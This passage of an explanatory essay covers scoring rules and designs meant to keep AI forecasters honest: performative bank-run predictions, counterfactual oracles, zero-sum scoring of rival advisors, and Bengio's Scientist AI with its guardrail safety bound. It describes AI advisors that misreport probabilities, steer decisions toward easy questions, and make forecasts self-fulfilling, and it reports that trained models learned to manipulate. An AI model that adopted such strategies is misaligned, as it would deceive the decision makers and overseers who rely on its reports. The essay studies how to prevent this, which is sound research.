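Honest reports on the clamp and the weld bring a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Reporting the clamp at 0.05 raises its share to 0.45 and the total to 0.54, so lying no longer reduces the penalty. The division is essential, because if the board chose at random but left the penalties unchanged, the penalty would be about 0.11 for lying and 0.24 for honesty.

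For the burst pipe, this remedy lowers the chance of stopping the leak only from 50% to 48%. But if the worse option might destroy the installation, the board cannot take it one time in twenty. A probability of one in a million would be safer, but the board would then almost never see that option's result. Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, and that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible option if a lottery selects it. If the advisor expects the board to ignore the lottery when the stakes are high, it can safely lie about those decisions.

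Random choice also does nothing about an advisor that gains directly from the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a corporate expert who misreports demand for certain products to steer research money to her own division. The paper develops scoring rules under which even such experts do best by reporting honestly. But to outweigh an interest this way, the board needs some idea of its size. The board may know the advisor's fee but not what else training has led the advisor to favor.

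### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome directly. Inflation forecasts affect what people buy, and so affect inflation. Researchers call this performative prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability *q*, the actual chance of a run becomes

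*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9).

A forecast is honest in this setting if it is still right after people have reacted to it, that is, if *f*(*q*) = *q*. Such a forecast is a fixed point, and this example has three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table gives the expected Brier penalty for these and two other forecasts.

| Announced probability | Resulting chance of a run | Expected penalty |
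|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 (fixed point) | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 (fixed point) | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 (fixed point) | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run very likely. Even if it had to be honest, it would score the same for reporting 0.1 as for reporting 0.9, although the difference matters greatly to the depositors.

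Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem in general. For any strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast is not the one with the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast short of certainty is almost never both honest and optimal. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the best forecast short of certainty satisfies

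|*q* − *f*(*q*)| = |*f*′(*q*)| × |*q* − 0.5|,

where *f*′(*q*) is how strongly the forecast moves the outcome. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the chance by 2, then *f*′ is 0.2 and the error is at most 0.1. In the researchers' simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

If a question has two possible answers and the forecast has limited influence, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. No scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible answers. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that avoids it.

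Another approach is to retrain the forecaster on the results of its earlier forecasts without rewarding it for influencing them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures reach fixed points or come close. In the bank example, a forecaster that always announces the frequency its last forecast produced settles at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. Both results are honest, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is safe or failing, without anyone having chosen between them.

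Hudson describes several ways influence could arise even if developers never intend to reward it. A model might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies might favor models whose predictions come true, whatever the reason. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it detects that its answers can change events.

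### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle" in 2017 to remove an AI's incentive to influence its readers. A newspaper using one would randomly choose one in twenty of the AI's forecasts, keep them unread, and score only those. The AI would receive the same fixed reward for each published forecast whatever happened, so readers' reactions couldn't affect its reward.

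The AI then predicts what will happen if nobody reads its forecast. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% without a published forecast. The AI reports 20%, and publishing that number lowers the chance to about 16%. The forecast is now slightly higher than the actual chance, but it is still correct about what would have happened if nobody had read it.

This could work well for a warning about a flood that the board can do nothing to prevent. It works less well for repairs, because the board wants to know what will happen if it follows the advice. If the board refuses every repair for which it has no report, then a repair whose report goes unread is never made, and there is no outcome to score the report against. The newspaper must also leave some forecasts unread, even when one might contain a warning of disaster.

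### Scoring advisors against each other

Hudson's own proposal is to score two or more predictors against each other. With two advisors, each one's score is the other's penalty minus its own. If the chosen option has a true chance *p* and the advisors report *q*₁ and *q*₂, the first advisor's expected score is

(*q*₂ − *p*)² − (*q*₁ − *p*)².

Because the term *p*(1 − *p*) has cancelled out, making the outcome more predictable now helps both advisors equally, so neither can gain an advantage by steering the board to an easy question.

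In the burst pipe example, suppose the board believes the more favorable report on each option. If one advisor reports the clamp at 0.05 while the other honestly reports 0.5, the board chooses the clamp and the first advisor loses 0.2025 to the second. If both understate the clamp, either can gain 0.2025 by reporting honestly instead. An advisor also loses by exaggerating. If it reports the weld at 0.9, the board chooses the weld and the advisor loses 0.64 to an honest rival.

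Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the decision maker takes the best option and all the advisors report honestly about it. Among symmetric scoring rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can guarantee this. The advisors have weaker reasons to be accurate about options the decision maker doesn't take. The decision maker can strengthen those reasons by occasionally choosing at random, and can exclude any option it would be unwilling to take.

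The options also need enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but not which dish. A predictor could then forecast that he won't enjoy the meal, which might lead him to order something cheap. Describing every detail creates a huge number of options, but advisors can compare groups of options instead of single ones. Repeatedly halving the list would find the best of 1,000 options in about ten comparisons.

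Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. For the ordinary training, Hudson deliberately let models learn from their influence on the decision maker. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's gains leveled off. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and gains kept rising. It also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

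These theorems assume that all the advisors know the true probabilities. Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work, along with tests on real data. The assumption matters most for a board whose advisors had similar training, because zero-sum scoring gives advisors no reason to correct errors they share. If neither advisor has heard of the third alloy, both report 0.9 for a repair whose true chance is 0.55, and neither loses anything to the other.

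### An advisor with no stake in the answer

Another approach is to build an advisor that isn't trying to earn a score through its effect on the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads LawZero's work on this idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals. It combines a world model that generates theories with an inference machine that uses them to calculate probabilities. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world, much like a counterfactual oracle.

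Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, say that a system's degree of agency depends on what it can do, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a formal argument. The first step is to change the training data, because a model trained to predict human text may also learn to repeat people's lies and expressions of self-interest. The Scientist AI's training data would instead separate facts from "communication acts". Measurements, completed computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time.

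For example, the data would not include "the valve is sound" just because an inspector wrote it. It would include "the inspector wrote on 3 May that the valve is sound", which is true even if the valve is cracked. The system then treats the valve's condition as an unknown fact that might explain the inspector's words. Suppose half of such valves are sound, and the inspector writes "sound" for 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the cracked ones. The probability that this valve is sound is

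0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 0.70.

A model that imitated the inspector would report that the valve was sound. The Scientist AI should report 0.70, and an overseer could separately ask it what the inspector would say.

A component called the Explainer proposes unknown facts that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. Whenever someone makes a claim, the Explainer has to include the truth of that claim among the possible facts. The Predictor can combine these probabilities into an answer and show the explanation alongside it.

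### The training target

The Predictor's training target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed set of data. If *P*₀ is the prior and *D* the data, the target for a statement *y* in context *x* is

*P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

The training penalty is zero only if the Predictor matches the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest because its answers depend only on the evidence and the prior, not on the effects the answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the evidence is poor.

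Training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning based on real-world results and keeping whichever version gives the best results after release. Later events can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

Bengio and colleagues express this neutrality as a symmetry. In one example, a number moves left or right at random, and the published forecast influences its direction. If left and right are otherwise equivalent, a neutral Predictor that pulled the number toward +5 would have to pull it equally toward −5 on the other side, so it could not reliably steer the number to +5. It could still steer toward zero, since zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore covers only outcomes that have equally likely counterparts.

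The Predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing an answer. If several forecasts would be self-consistent, as with the bank, separate software has to choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit. It might choose the forecast of 0.1 because a bank run is harmful. The choice still involves a value judgment, but people can see who made it.

An overseer would want to know whether she can trust the high probabilities the Predictor reports. Bengio and colleagues define a failure as a near-certain report that the posterior doesn't support, such as a report above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, provided that the Predictor approaches the posterior on the kinds of question people ask. The Predictor can still be overconfident on individual questions. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power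 Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says the resulting system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

### Ten thousand coordinated errors

Training never reaches the target exactly, so it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. In the proposed system, designers name a harmful event, and a guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would raise the probability of that event too much. A Predictor is dangerous if it would still raise the risk above a chosen limit with the guardrail in place. This generally requires it to underestimate harm on many related questions.

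Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how far they are from the target, and prove that at any point in training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The researchers expect *R* to be small because few patterns of error would serve a harmful plan, and *C* to be modest because training never rewards harmful consequences.

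The researchers illustrate *R* with a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The researchers call the 1% illustrative and say their theorem does not assume independence.

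But a neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent. A single bias that lowered every estimate of harm could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in 1,000 had such a bias, *R* could be around 0.001 however many users were at risk, and the bound would guarantee nothing once *C* reached 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that many Predictors share. The theorem is a short calculation, so the case for safety depends almost entirely on evidence that *R* and *C* are small.

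### What the argument assumes

The arguments for accuracy and safety also depend on other assumptions. The right-hand column gives an example of how each could fail for the board.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The data correctly separate facts from claims | The records list "the repair worked" as a fact because a stuck gauge read normal |
| The prior and the data are neutral | A supplier fills the records with selected successes |
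| The true explanation is among the hypotheses, and the data are informative enough to find it | The evidence cannot distinguish the third alloy from the good one |
| The same causal laws govern the past and the future | A new kind of lining fails in a way that no past material did |
| Facts explain the data better than claims alone, and factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | "The repair worked" comes to mean "engineers would approve it" |
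| With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | It does so for pumps but not for dam linings |
| Training does not reward consequences | The company keeps the version that wins more approvals |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare, and training does not favor them | One bias lowers every estimate of harm |
| The designers name the right harms, and the guardrail catches them | Many small risks, each acceptable alone, add up to a disaster |
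| Withholding an answer is safe | The advisor stays silent before a flood |

The assumption about ordinary meaning matters most for questions whose answers cannot be checked. Bengio and colleagues argue that a statement such as "the valve is sound" has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and claims from many sources, so a distorted meaning would make the data harder to explain. This is plausible for valves, because people sometimes cut them open. It is less convincing for facts that nobody has ever measured, where the human judgments in the data may all share the same mistake.

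Friedl and colleagues raise the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as an objection to the design. Bengio and colleagues claim to have solved it only partly, and accept that the Predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in language. They argue that their safety argument does not need a full solution, because the Predictor would still have to make many coordinated errors to be dangerous. But ruling out a large harmful plan does not ensure that an overseer gets the truth about one valve.

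Bengio and colleagues' argument also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people's misuse of accurate predictions, and interactions among several Predictors. It does not establish that an agent built around the Predictor would be safe. In practice, nobody can directly calculate *R* or *C*. Researchers could disprove a claim that they are small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

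### From argument to working system

Bengio is confident about the approach. He told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers can train an honest system by changing only the training objective and how they process the data.

Those two changes would still take a lot of work. The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. Exact Bayesian inference usually takes too much computation, so the Predictor can only approximate its target. The Predictor also would not start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to train a large system without knowing whether it would match its competitors. Bengio and colleagues argue that relabeled data contain everything an ordinary model needs to predict text, but they have not tested whether current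 training methods would produce equally capable systems.

They consider the objection that useful AI has to act, for example by running experiments and using tools, so companies that build agents would outcompete those that build pure predictors. They reply that separate software could perform these actions under explicit rules while the Predictor remained neutral. This would make the system more useful, but it would bring back some of the risks of agents, which the safety argument does not cover.

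Timing is also a problem. The 2025 proposal describes leading AI companies as already focused on general-purpose agents, and a safer design cannot help overseers whose advisors were built another way. The Scientist AI might help sooner as a guardrail for those agents, since it would not have to replace them. But it would need to estimate harm well enough to judge agents that may be more capable than it is.

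The published evidence so far is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a Scientist AI, although it cites a 2022 method for inferring causal structures, by Tristan Deleu and others, as an early implementation of the Bayesian approach. Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model on relabeled data and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. They also propose asking the model about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, then checking whether the answers differ when they should. The board could run a version of this test on old valves that a laboratory had cut open. If the advisor gave the same probability to "this valve is sound" and "an inspector would call this valve sound" even for valves with hidden cracks, the relabeling would have failed.
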